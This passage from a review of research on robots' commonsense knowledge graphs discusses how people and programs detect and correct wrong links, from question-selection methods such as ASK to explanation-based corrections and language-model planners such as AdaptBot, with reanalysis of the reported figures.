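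Typing a correction becomes more attractive when the graph is too large to display. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) stored a robot's graph of an outdoor area, with 314 objects and nearly 16,000 small patches of ground, in a database. A language model translated a person's request into a database query that retrieved only the relevant part. They give the example of a fire hydrant missing from the graph. A user could mention that it is near a certain rock, and the program would have to find the rock and work out where to add the hydrant. They tested how well the system followed instructions and answered questions about the scene, so their results do not show how reliably it would make such corrections.

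A program that interprets a sentence can also change more than the person intended. "Forks aren't food" clearly calls for removing one link, but "don't put bottles in the fridge" might mean only the bleach or every bottle in the house. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) includes a study of people correcting a simulated robot, with a questionnaire on whether the robot wrongly changed parts of the task that were already correct. Studies of deleted links could usefully check for the same problem, which would require testing the robot on things it got right before the correction as well as on the mistake that prompted it.

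## Letting the robot choose which links to ask about

With the interfaces described so far, a person has to find the wrong link. A robot can instead ask about its own links, for example "Is a spoon metal?", and delete the ones that the person rejects. Nobody would answer a question about every link, so the robot has to choose which ones to ask about. In 2017, Chernova and colleagues tested a way of choosing called Actively Situated Knowledge (ASK). It settled 195 links with 84 questions, but their paper leaves unclear how many correct links it deleted.

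### How ASK works

ASK is meant for the properties and uses of objects, which a robot cannot easily learn by looking. The program first connects the properties to one another with relations from ConceptNet, such as (aluminum, is a, metal) and (glass, has property, recyclable). It lists the properties that are materials. It also looks up an association value for each object and property, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely ConceptNet relates the two words, and ignores values below 0.07. For each object, it then proceeds as follows:

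1. It asks about the property with the strongest association, then the one with the weakest, and keeps alternating among those still open.
2. If the person confirms a material, the program accepts any broader material and rejects the unrelated ones. An aluminum object is metal and not wood.
3. After any yes, it also accepts what the graph states about the confirmed property. If metal is opaque, a metal object is opaque. It still has to ask about narrower kinds, such as aluminum.
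4. After a no, it rejects the narrower kinds, so an object that is not metal is not tin. It keeps asking about the rejected property's own properties, because something that is not metal may still be recyclable.
5. When every property has an answer, it keeps only the true links.

The paper describes step 1 inconsistently, in one sentence as ranking properties by their association with the object and in the next as ranking them by their association with each other. The example below uses the association with the object.

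Suppose the graph links *spoon* to eight properties, with these invented values: metal 0.60, wood 0.45, shiny 0.40, plastic 0.33, opaque 0.25, aluminum 0.20, recyclable 0.15 and tin 0.09. It also states that aluminum and tin are metals, and that metal is opaque and recyclable. In a household with steel spoons, four questions settle all eight links:

| Question | Answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
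| Is a spoon metal? | Yes | metal, opaque, recyclable | wood, plastic |
| Is it tin? | No | | tin |
| Is it shiny? | Yes | shiny | |
| Is it aluminum? | No | | aluminum |

A household with wooden spoons would have to answer five questions. Answering no to metal rules out tin and aluminum, but the program still has to ask about recyclable, wood, opaque and shiny.

Asking about the extremes is an unusual strategy. A question with two equally likely answers yields one bit of information, while one with a 95 per cent chance of a yes yields only about 0.29 bits. Many programs therefore ask the questions whose answers are most uncertain. *Whose Is This?* (2026), for example, describes a robot that asks about objects whose owner is uncertain. A likely yes can still be useful to ASK, because confirming one material also answers the questions about the others. Chernova and colleagues did not compare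 their order with any other.

### 84 questions for 195 links

For the test, the program built a graph from the names of 31 household objects, with 195 property links. An expert answered 84 questions, fewer than three per object, and the program inferred the rest. The researchers compared the result with a reference graph in which an expert had checked every link. Their measure was a dissimilarity index:

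dissimilarity = links found in only one of the two graphs ÷ links found in either graph

The score is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no link in common. ASK scored 0.11, and its graph contained six links that the reference graph did not.

The paper also reports "50 pruned property edges" in the corrected graph, which could mean that ASK removed 50 links or that 50 remained. If it removed 50, then 145 remained, six of them wrong. Let *m* be the number of correct links that ASK removed by mistake. The index is then (6 + *m*) / (145 + *m*), which equals 0.11 when *m* is about 11. If 50 links remained, the index is (6 + *m*) / (50 + *m*). This is already 0.12 when *m* is zero, slightly above the reported score, so ASK can have removed almost no correct links.

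How useful the method looks also depends on which of these readings we choose. The last row of this table gives an estimated score for asking the expert about 84 links chosen at random and inferring nothing from the answers.

| | If 50 links were removed | If 50 links remained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong links before correction | about 45 of 195 | about 151 of 195 |
| Wrong links after ASK | 6 | 6 |
| Correct links lost | about 11 | about 0 |
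| Dissimilarity before correction | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Dissimilarity after ASK | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Expected after 84 random questions | 0.15 | 0.66 |

ASK did only a little better than random questions if it removed 50 links, but far better if 50 remained. Random questions would not have deleted any correct links.

The figures do not settle whether "pruned" has its usual meaning of "removed". The paper uses the six superfluous links to illustrate what a score of 0.11 means. That makes sense only if those links account for nearly all of the difference, which requires a total of about 55 links. On the other hand, 151 wrong links would be 77 per cent of the graph, while the raters in the audit by Hwang and colleagues rejected only 7.5 per cent of their ConceptNet sample.

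### When ASK's shortcuts fail

Chernova and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only one material per object is a simplification. This is risky here because the 31 names refer to kinds of object. Cups can be ceramic or plastic, so confirming that a cup is ceramic deletes the correct link between cups and plastic. If ASK did lose 11 correct links, this rule is a likely cause. The rule suits individual objects better, but it still fails for a knife with a steel blade and a wooden handle. A robot that knew only about the steel might put the knife in the dishwasher and ruin the handle.

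The inferences also depend on ConceptNet's links between properties, which nobody checks. ASK keeps a link only if the person confirms it or the program infers it from another answer. If the experts' answers were consistent, the six superfluous links must have come from inference. Even a link that is true in general can cause such an error. For example, glass is recyclable, but many recycling programs that take bottles refuse drinking glasses.

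ASK has no protection against wrong answers. Each of the 84 answers settled 2.3 links on average, so a person who got one answer in 20 wrong would make about four mistakes and affect around ten links. An expert also made the reference graph, and the paper does not state whether the same person answered the questions. If so, the score measures how well ASK reproduces one person's opinions with fewer questions, and any error that person made both times would go unnoticed.

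Mazumder, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous and Interactive Factual Knowledge Learning in Verification Dialogues*, describe a chatbot that asks its user for missing facts when it cannot answer a question. They also assume that every answer is correct, but they let the user skip questions and limit the number of questions per request. ASK continues until it has settled every property. Chernova and colleagues concede that 84 questions is a lot and suggest spreading them over several days.

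ASK would probably save fewer questions about uses, which this test did not cover. Confirming that an object is made of metal usually rules out wood, but confirming one use does not rule out another, since a knife that can pare can also scratch.

### Confirming each new fact

ASK starts with a full graph and removes links. *Knowledge Acquisition and Completion for Long-Term Human-Robot Interactions using Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Bartoli, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can start with an empty graph and asks before it adds anything.

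When the robot's camera detects a bottle, the program picks one of its known relations at random, such as *has material*. An embedding predicts the tail, such as *plastic*, and the robot asks whether the bottle is plastic. If the user agrees, the program stores the link. If not, the robot asks for the right material and stores that. The robot also tells the user what it has stored so that the user can correct any misunderstanding.

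The robot alternates between gathering facts and retraining the embedding. It can switch when it has collected enough data, when its battery runs low, or at night. A person approves every fact gathered this way, but retraining lets the robot answer general questions about things nobody has taught it, so it can give answers that no one has approved.

Bartoli and colleagues trained the embedding in six sessions, each with a new batch of household facts. With ordinary training, the model forgot much of what it had learned. For test questions about the first batch, the right answer was among the model's top ten answers 71 per cent of the time after the first session, but 50 per cent after the sixth. According to the paper's graphs, a version designed to retain earlier knowledge avoided this decline.

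A stricter score, the mean reciprocal rank, matters more to the person answering. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the first batch, it fell from 0.57 to 0.20. The share of correct first guesses cannot exceed this score, so by the end at most a fifth of first guesses were right. A user of such a robot would often have to say no and supply the answer, although some guesses scored as wrong may have been true facts missing from the test data.

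The paper does not report how many questions people answered or how often they made mistakes. Choosing relations at random can also waste the user's time, since the robot is as likely to ask about something trivial as about something it needs to know.

### What the questions cost

Researchers have long worried that a robot that asked too many questions would annoy its teacher. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot that asked questions every turn, only under certain conditions, or only on request. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews that study and reports that the questions improved what the robot learned but did not significantly shorten the teaching.

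The most informative questions can also be hard to answer. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019) that such questions can slow people down or lead them into errors. In their study with 26 people, balancing the value of each question against the flow of the conversation was a good compromise. ASK deals with one object at a time, which probably helps, but jumping between the object's most and least likely properties may not.

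Two studies from 2026 measured the burden on people directly. In EgoAsk, 18 people wearing smart glasses tidied household objects and taught a robot who owned each one and what it was for. In one round, they decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, the robot asked up to three questions per object, during the tidying or afterwards.

| Average rating, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | No questions | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards |
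|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Effort of working out what the robot still lacked | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Need to recall what they had done with the object | 3.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Questions did not change the overall workload, but they meant people didn't have to guess what information the robot needed. There was only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, and 11 of the 18 participants preferred them anyway. The robot's acknowledgements were less satisfactory. One participant complained, "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." Hu and colleagues did not check whether the stored facts were correct, so the graph could have been poor even if the conversation was pleasant.

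*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked images. One version of the robot called for help whenever it was stuck or making no progress. A second version had learned to call when it was unlikely to manage alone and a person was likely to help. The second version made 10.7 calls per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for the first, and explored 678 square meters, compared with 596. People's workload was 39 out of 100 with the second version and 44 with the first. It was highest, at 52, when the robot never called, probably because people had to keep watching it.

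This robot needed directions around obstacles rather than facts about objects, so the numbers do not apply to ASK, but the principle might. A household robot could skip questions whose answers would not change what it does, such as whether a spoon is shiny.

### Asking about dangerous links first

A robot that counts every mistake equally will ask the wrong questions. *PACT* (2026) proposes to score a robot's questioning by dividing the robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that acts correctly 80 per cent of the time without asking scores 0.80. If asking one question every two steps raises its accuracy to 95 per cent, its score falls to 0.95 / 1.5, or 0.63. The robot therefore scores higher when it never asks, even if one of the extra mistakes involves a dangerous substance such as bleach.

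EgoAsk's program scores the usefulness of each possible question by rating it from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing, rating it again for value to future tasks, and multiplying the two. A question unrelated to the current activity therefore scores zero. For example, the robot would not ask about the bleach while someone drinks coffee, even if its mistake about the bleach could be dangerous.

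A better rule for safety would multiply a link's chance of being wrong by how often the robot uses it and by the harm of each mistake. In the earlier household example, if the monthly search for cinnamon has a 40 per cent chance of wasting a minute, the expected loss is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8 minutes a year. The robot uses the link (bleach, used for, rinse glasses) every day. Suppose the program gives that link only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.01 × 365, or about 3.7 a year. A program that asked about its least certain link would start with cinnamon, but it should start with bleach if one mistake with bleach is worse than about 80 seconds of searching.

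The program would need a source of information about what is harmful, and the graph is a poor one if its links about bleach are wrong. A developer could write a short list of hazardous objects by hand and require a direct answer for every link that involves one, instead of letting the program infer answers as ASK does.

None of the studies in this section tested such a rule on a graph of everyday facts. The closest precedent is 2022 work by Xie and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, in which a robot asked for help in situations that might be irreversible.

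### When people give different answers

A robot that asks only one person may store an unusual opinion. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people judge 4,407 everyday statements, about 23 people per statement. For example, 89 per cent of the raters for one statement agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic. A robot that asked one of these raters at random would have deleted that link about one time in nine.

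The researchers scored each statement by how widely people agreed on it and how well they predicted one another's views. When they randomly split the participants in half, the two halves' scores had a correlation of only 0.60. Some of the difference between the halves is due to chance, because each had only about a dozen raters per statement. People agreed more about facts than opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. This is encouraging for questions about materials, but less so for questions about the right way to load a dishwasher.

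Many disagreements within a household do not need to be resolved. If two people keep their coffee in different places, the graph can store a link for each person. EgoAsk records who each fact is about, and *Whose Is This?* allows an object to have several owners.

Sometimes the robot has to choose, for example when there is only one jar of coffee. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing arguments for and against each option. The program subtracts the strength of the objections from that of the supporting arguments to get a number *E*. It then moves the option's starting value towards 1 if *E* is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative, by *E*² / (1 + *E*²) of the distance.

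Suppose the refrigerator has a starting value of 0.5 as the place for the coffee. One person gives a reason for it with a strength of 0.8, and another raises an objection with a strength of 0.4, so *E* is 0.4 and the value rises to 0.57. If the robot then sees that the coffee is usually in the pantry and counts this as an objection of 0.6, *E* becomes −0.2 and the value drops to 0.48.

Civit and colleagues demonstrate the method with a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things from an assistive robot. Their analysis also shows that the initial strengths can shape the outcome, so whoever sets them has a good deal of power over the others. The method is designed for preferences and would be a bad way to decide whether bleach is safe for rinsing glasses. A cautious developer could let a single objection block a link like that, however many people approve.

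## An experiment with non-experts correcting a robot's beliefs

A robot that chooses its own questions may ask about links that never affect what it does. A person can instead wait until the robot does something odd, ask why, and correct whichever reason is wrong. Daruna and colleagues tested parts of this process in 2022. People with no training in robotics chose the right correction 86.6 per cent of the time, and a simulated cleaning robot that received corrections at this rate succeeded in 250 of 500 runs, compared with 187 without corrections. However, the researchers generated the robot's corrections by calculation, assuming that somebody had checked every wrong fact.

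### Explaining an embedding with a decision tree

The robot in this study draws its conclusions from an embedding, so there is no path of links to display. The embedding may accept (cleaning rag, used to, wipe), but only because of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Daruna and colleagues therefore train a second, simpler model to imitate the embedding, and take the explanation from that model:

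1. The user asks something like "Why do you think a cleaning rag is used to wipe?", which identifies the inference to explain.
2. The program collects facts that the embedding accepts. It starts with the stored facts, then swaps the head or tail of each one for similar concepts and keeps any new facts that the embedding also accepts.
3. It selects nearby facts, which have the same relation and similar concepts, such as (sponge, used to, wipe).
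4. For each nearby fact, it searches the collected facts for paths between the head and the tail. It records only the sequence of relations along each path.
5. It trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about these paths, to reproduce the embedding's verdicts.
6. It notes which paths the tree used for the cleaning rag, finds objects that complete them, and puts the result into a sentence template.

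In this invented example, the tree has to imitate four verdicts:

| Object | Kept with something used to wipe? | Can itself be wiped? | Embedding accepts (object, used to, wipe)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning rag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sponge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radio | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pillow | No | No | No |

The tree needs only two questions. The first, whether the object is kept with something used to wipe, rules out the pillow. The second, whether the object can itself be wiped, rules out the radio.

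One of the paper's own explanations gives a similar argument. A cleaning rag is often in a cabinet, a cabinet can contain a towel, and a towel is used to wipe, so the rag may be used to wipe too. The facts and the conclusion are correct, but the argument is poor, because the same cabinet might contain a radio. The tree is built from patterns that match the embedding's predictions, and a person might not accept such a pattern as a reason.

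The method also complicates correction. An explanation can include facts that the embedding classifies as true but that nobody stored. If a person rejects one of those, there is no link to delete, so a developer would have to add the fact to the training data with the label "false".

Daruna and colleagues used a score called F1 fidelity to measure how well the tree imitates the embedding. The score is 100 if both models classify exactly the same facts as true, and it falls when they disagree about a fact. Their method scored 98.9, compared with 87.9 for XKE, an earlier method that uses a linear model instead of a tree. Replacing the linear model with a tree raised the score to 95.2, and training each tree only on nearby facts accounted for the rest of the increase.

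A high fidelity score means that the copy's outputs usually match the embedding's, even if the embedding is wrong. If the embedding classifies "a sponge is used to microwave" as true, a faithful copy does too. This is useful here because the person needs to see the robot's mistake. But two models can produce the same output in different ways, and Daruna and colleagues describe fidelity as only a proxy for whether the explanation reflects the embedding's reasoning.

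### Which answers people preferred

The researchers first checked whether people wanted such explanations. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and showed them short videos of a robot cleaning a home. Each video stopped after one action and displayed a question, which for some workers was about purpose, such as "Why will you move to the sink?", and for others was about knowledge, such as why the robot expected to find a washing sponge there.

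Everyone then chose the better of two answers. One was generated from the robot's plan by an existing method, for example that the robot was going to the sink to get the scrubber. The other was an explanation from the decision tree. The researchers excluded 17 workers who failed any of four attention checks, which included nonsense such as taking the scrubber to slay a dragon later. That left 33 workers and 15 interactions.

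In 11 of the 15 interactions, the type of question had a statistically significant effect on which answer people chose. The answer about the plan was always more popular for questions about purpose, and the tree's explanation was usually more popular for questions about knowledge. The difference was least clear when the robot picked up a cleaning rag to wipe something, perhaps because the argument about the cabinet was so weak.

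These results show that people notice which answer fits the question. They are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because the alternative did not address questions about knowledge. Someone who asks why a sponge should be in the sink, for example, learns little from hearing what the robot will do with it.

### Eighteen workers and 96 questions

To give the robot false beliefs for the correction study, the researchers took facts from VirtualHome and randomly corrupted 30 per cent of those for each relation. This imitated a robot that misidentifies objects and what they are for. An embedding trained on the resulting data often made nonsensical inferences, such as (sponge, used to, microwave).

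The program then generated explanations for inferences that this embedding got wrong. There were more than 10,000, so the researchers sampled 96 questions. For each supporting fact in an explanation, workers chose the "most correct" option from a list containing the fact itself, three replacements that the embedding rated most plausible, and "None of the above".

Nineteen new workers took part, and the researchers excluded one who scored below chance in the practice round. The other 18 answered 16 questions each, which gave three answers per question. The researchers used the majority answer, which was right 86.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. A single random guess among five options would be right 20 per cent of the time.

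A robot in a home would probably have only one person to ask. If each worker is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, at least two out of three are right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This equals 0.866 when *p* is about 0.77, so a single worker may have been right only 77 per cent of the time. That percentage would be higher if the workers tended to make mistakes on the same questions, because voting would have helped less.

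The accuracy also combines correct answers that are not equally useful to the robot. Recognizing that a sponge belongs in the sink gives the robot a fact it can use, but choosing "None of the above" tells it only that its current belief is wrong. Daruna and colleagues do not report how often each was the right answer.

Every worker saw the explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. The workers might have done just as well with the lists of facts alone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study that compares corrections made with and without explanations, although its participants correct a robot by demonstrating a task. They do this after receiving no feedback, watching the robot's behavior, or receiving an explanation of what the robot has not yet learned.

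### Retraining the robot

The researchers then repaired 86.6 per cent of the corrupted facts, trained a new embedding on the result, and compared it with the one trained on the corrupted facts.

| | Corrupted facts | After the calculated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts that were wrong | 30% | about 4% |
| Link prediction (mean reciprocal rank) | 32.1% | 69.9% |
| Successful cleaning runs out of 500 | 187 | 250 |

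In link prediction, the embedding ranks all the candidates for the missing head or tail of a true fact. A score of 32.1 per cent is roughly what it would get by always ranking the right answer third. At 69.9 per cent, the right answer comes first much more often.

The cleaning runs used the system from the 2021 paper by Daruna and colleagues, in which a robot repeats a task after one demonstration and looks for substitutes when something is missing. Each of the 50 demonstrations was followed by runs in 10 altered homes, where the cleaning object had moved, been replaced by another type, or both. A robot that simply repeated the demonstration succeeded in 9 of the 500 runs, and one that chose substitutes at random succeeded in 22. Even with 30 per cent of its facts corrupted, the embedding did far better than choosing substitutes at random.

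The repair also stopped some absurd behavior. With the corrupted facts, the robot had tried to dust with a computer and a radio, wipe with a crayon, and disinfect with a toaster, a television, a candle and a pillow.

The success rate may understate this benefit. In the 2021 system, the robot tries up to 12 places, 8 objects and 4 actions until it finds a plan that works, so a robot that dusts a shelf with a radio and then finds the duster can still succeed. In a real home, the radio might scratch the shelf before the robot finds the duster, so the number of bad attempts matters too. Daruna and colleagues list examples of those attempts but do not count them.

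### A repair that nobody carried out

The published code, *explainable-kge*, shows how the researchers made the repair. Following its instructions, the user copies the workers' average accuracy into a script as a correction rate. The script uses that rate, rather than the workers' individual answers, to generate the corrected dataset, and then trains a new embedding on it.

The dataset contains about 6,600 facts, so corrupting 30 per cent makes about 2,000 of them wrong. In the calculation, corrections fix about 1,700 of these and leave about 270 wrong. Doing this with real people would require finding all 2,000 wrong facts and showing each one to three workers. At 16 questions per worker, that would take about 370 people.

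The calculation assumes that people leave every correct fact unchanged. In practice, nobody knows in advance which facts are wrong, so people would also check correct facts and introduce errors into some of them. If workers checked the entire dataset and were 86.6 per cent accurate on every fact, corrupted or not, they would leave about 270 wrong facts in place and turn about 620 correct ones into errors. The share of wrong facts would then be 13.4 per cent, which is better than 30 per cent but much worse than 4 per cent. The rate at which workers would change correct facts into errors is unknown, because they saw explanations only for wrong inferences.

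A real household might do better than the calculation suggests, because the calculation treats all wrong facts alike, including those about objects the family does not own. People at home would mostly ask about things they had seen the robot do, so their corrections would concentrate on the facts it uses. A hundred corrections chosen this way could improve its behavior more than a hundred chosen at random.

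Such a robot would also have to update its embedding many times as corrections came in, but the correction experiment used only one round of repair. *Using Multi-Relational Embeddings as Knowledge Graph Representations for Robotics Applications* (Daruna, 2022), the dissertation that includes this work, also presents methods for updating an embedding in stages.

### Random errors are easier to spot

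A random change usually produces nonsense. People can see that a sponge isn't used to microwave without knowing anything about the household. Real errors are often more plausible, such as (coffee, stored in, refrigerator) in a home where the coffee is in the pantry, or a blender that cuts butter. Cameras also tend to make plausible mistakes, so a real one would be more likely to confuse a sponge with a bar of soap than with a television.

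*CoDEx* (2020), a set of tests for knowledge graph models, reports that models could tell true facts from randomly generated false ones with almost 100 per cent accuracy, but were 13 to 19 percentage points less accurate when the false facts were plausible. People's accuracy may not fall as much, since they know things about kitchens that are not in the graph. But the crowd workers in the audit by Hwang and colleagues often disagreed about everyday facts, so 86.6 per cent is probably too high for plausible errors.

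The list of options also made the task easier, since the workers only had to recognize a better fact, whereas Honda's engineers had to follow links through a graph to find the faulty one. But the list may have made the task harder when more than one option was true. If a sponge could be in the sink or on the counter, a worker has to guess which the researchers consider "most correct", and could lose a point for choosing a true fact.

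### Why half the runs still failed

The repair removed about 87 per cent of the wrong facts, but the success rate rose only from 37.4 to 50 per cent. Daruna and colleagues did not test the robot with uncorrupted facts, so it is unclear how high the rate could have gone. In their 2021 paper, a similar system with uncorrupted facts succeeded in 71.8 per cent of 500 simulated runs. If that was also the limit here, the repair reversed a little over a third of the drop that the corruption caused. The comparison is rough because the earlier system used a different embedding and a slightly different set of facts.

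One likely reason is that a run can depend on several conclusions at once. In the 2021 tests, each altered home had only one valid solution. The robot succeeded in 86.4 per cent of runs where it only had to find an object in a new place, but in 67.4 per cent of runs where it needed a new action, a new object and a new place. A few remaining errors could therefore cause many runs to fail, particularly if they concern objects that the robot often needs.

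The gain of 63 runs may also be partly due to chance. The paper describes one randomly corrupted dataset, and a different random 30 per cent might have included more or fewer of the facts that matter for cleaning. Repeating the experiment with several corrupted datasets would show how much the gain varies.

Nobody appears to have published a replication. The code includes the datasets and the workers' answers, so other researchers can check the accuracy figure and retrain the embeddings. It does not include the simulation experiment, although it refers readers to a separate simulator.

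### Finding the error without a list

In *CE-MRS*, a later study from the same lab, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people at a US university to check plans for a team of four emergency vehicles. A program had computed each plan from a table of the vehicles' abilities and speeds and the requirements of seven tasks, such as clearing debris and rescuing people. In four of six scenarios, the researchers had put five errors into the table. This table is not a graph of everyday facts, but the participants had a harder job than the crowd workers because they had to find the wrong entries and supply the right values.

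Participants could ask why a particular vehicle was not doing a particular task. The program then computed the alternative plan and explained how it differed. In one case, it reported that sending the dump truck instead of the ambulance would take 32 per cent longer, and gave the dump truck's speed as 4 meters per second and the ambulance's as 40. The ambulance's correct speed was 8, so an attentive participant could find the error in the explanation.

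Half the participants received these explanations, and the other half received tables from an earlier method.

| | New explanations | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Average number of unnecessary changes | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Faulty scenarios that ended with at least one error | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgments about whether the first plan was sound | 77.3% | 69.7% |
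| Correct judgments about whether any errors remained | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The explanations more than doubled the share of errors that people fixed, which is better evidence that good explanations help than the 2022 study provides. Even with explanations, people missed more than a third of the errors. This suggests that 86.6 per cent would be hard to reach if people had to search for mistakes themselves, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

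The last row is the most worrying because most people misjudged whether they had finished, so they might approve a plan that was still wrong. Someone could correct a household robot's belief about the radio, see it dust properly, and get no sign that it would still disinfect a table with a candle. Schneider and colleagues recommend further work on helping people judge whether a solution is correct.

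### Corrections in people's own words

People who live with a robot would probably rather tell it what is wrong than choose from a list. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) studies this with SAMI, a program that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to one another. A language model reads the students' posts and stores their locations, hobbies and courses in a knowledge graph. SAMI is not a robot, but its users, more than 11,000 over ten semesters, often asked for corrections. Some reported errors, such as a former home recorded as the current one. Others had moved and wanted to update their details.

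Kim and colleagues built a correction system and tested it on 20 cases based on real student data, using short messages they wrote themselves. The system had to identify the step that caused the problem, change the graph and explain the change. It changed the graph correctly in 18 cases and did all three things correctly in 15. Most of the errors came from very brief messages, such as "It's ML for Trading" from a student whose course the program had recorded as machine learning. When the researchers wrote more detailed messages, the system succeeded in all 20 cases.

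Students know where they live, so they are reliable about these facts. People are equally reliable about where the coffee is in their own homes, but less reliable about whether a cleaning product will damage a countertop.

A spoken correction may also apply to more than what it mentions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives the example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which the system broadens to all electronics. The robot learns which features of a scene matter, such as its distance from a laptop, and a language model can add, generalize or remove a feature. In simulated tests where a correction called for a more general feature, an earlier method that could only add features scored 0.59, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behavior to 1 for the best. The calculated repair by Daruna and colleagues treats each fact separately, but someone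 who tells a robot not to dust with a radio presumably means televisions as well. Retraining might extend the correction to similar objects, but could also extend it too far.

### Checking what people tell the robot

If a majority of three workers is wrong about one time in seven, a robot should not accept every correction unchecked. *Human Interaction for Collaborative Semantic SLAM using Extended Reality* (2025) describes a headset that people use to help a robot divide its map of a building into rooms. Their corrections made the map more complete, but choosing the wrong walls can spread errors through the map, so the interface asks users to confirm their choices first.

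Asking people to confirm their corrections catches slips but not mistaken beliefs. *AVALON* (2026) describes a robot that, when a person reports a physical change affecting the current task, checks it on site before rewriting its memory. The robot leaves other reports until a later task makes them relevant. It stores permissions, such as where it is allowed to go, separately because a camera cannot observe them.

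*SPARK* (2026) corrects a robot's memory without a person's help. A program looks for doubtful entries, sends the robot back to inspect those places, and removes or replaces what turns out to be wrong. The researchers tested it with 158 questions about four simulated outdoor areas, and they note that correcting wrongly stored information has received little attention. Looking again works for correcting the position of a bench or a bottle, but the cleaning robot could not have learned that way that a pillow is no use for disinfecting a table.

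## Robots that combine language models with an editable graph

Most of the robots described so far took their everyday knowledge from a graph, or from an embedding trained on one. By late 2026, a general-purpose language model can supply much of that knowledge and also control the robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. No model could do some of the chores. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. On a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of trials across 16 tasks, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. An earlier version had succeeded in 19.6 per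 cent two months before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control programs, ahead of every system designed for robots.

Such a model's information about sponges or coffee is in its weights, so there is no link to delete, but a person can still add information to the text it receives. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese news report, describes a simulated robot that gripped a cooking pot too awkwardly to lift it, although its language model had recognized the pot. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handle, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. Such an instruction works only while it is in the model's input. If the robot is to hold the pot properly next month, a program has to store the instruction and supply it again.

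The humanoid test included a simple store of this kind. Each model practiced a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written, then used them in ten new scenes. A person could open those files and correct a bad note, but Artificial Analysis tested only the models' own notes. A graph is more orderly, because a program can look up one fact in it without interpreting a page of text.

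### How AdaptBot works

Singh, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptBot*, combined a language model with a small graph and a person who answers questions. One part of the graph describes kinds of object, with links such as (apple, sliceable, true). The other describes the current state of particular objects, such as (apple1, location, fridge). The robot handles a request as follows:

1. The program gives the language model the task, a list of objects in the home and one worked example, such as how to make coffee. The model returns a sequence of actions.
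2. The program looks up the objects and actions in the graph. If an omelette recipe calls for a skillet and the graph has none, the program searches for a matching word, including broader and narrower terms, and may substitute *pan*.
3. If everything now matches, the robot carries out the plan and the program updates the state of each object.
4. If something still doesn't match, or an action fails, the program describes the problem to the language model and requests a new plan. It does this up to a fixed number of times.
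5. If the plan still contains an unknown object or action, the program asks a person. The person can say that the robot has confused it with something else, that it does not exist in this home, or that it does. In the last case, the program asks about its type, location and attributes, such as whether it can be fried, and adds the answers to the graph.

Singh and colleagues considered using embeddings to find substitutes in step 2, but chose plain word matching because people can follow the resulting changes more easily.

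### What the graph and the person added

Researchers tested AdaptBot in simulation on 30 recipes and 12 cleaning and tidying tasks, using two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Eighteen experts scored the results from 0 to 20, with at least three scoring each task. The "success rate" is the average score as a percentage, so 91 per cent means an average of about 18 out of 20, not that 91 per cent of the dishes turned out right.

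| Tasks and model | Model alone | With the graph | With the graph and a person | Links in the graph before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, GPT-4o | 45.2% | 57.0% | 91.1% | 772 → 845 |
| Cooking, GPT-3.5 | 25.4% | 34.0% | 92.1% | 772 → 869 |
| Cleaning, GPT-4o | 42.3% | 44.0% | 75.7% | 313 → 331 |
| Cleaning, GPT-3.5 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% | 313 → 397 |

The graph alone added 2 to 12 points, and the person's corrections added 32 to 58. In the cleaning tasks with GPT-4o, the graph gained only one object, a mopping cloth, and the score rose by 32 points. A stronger model would probably need less help with recipes, but even the best model cannot infer from its training whether a particular home has a mopping cloth.

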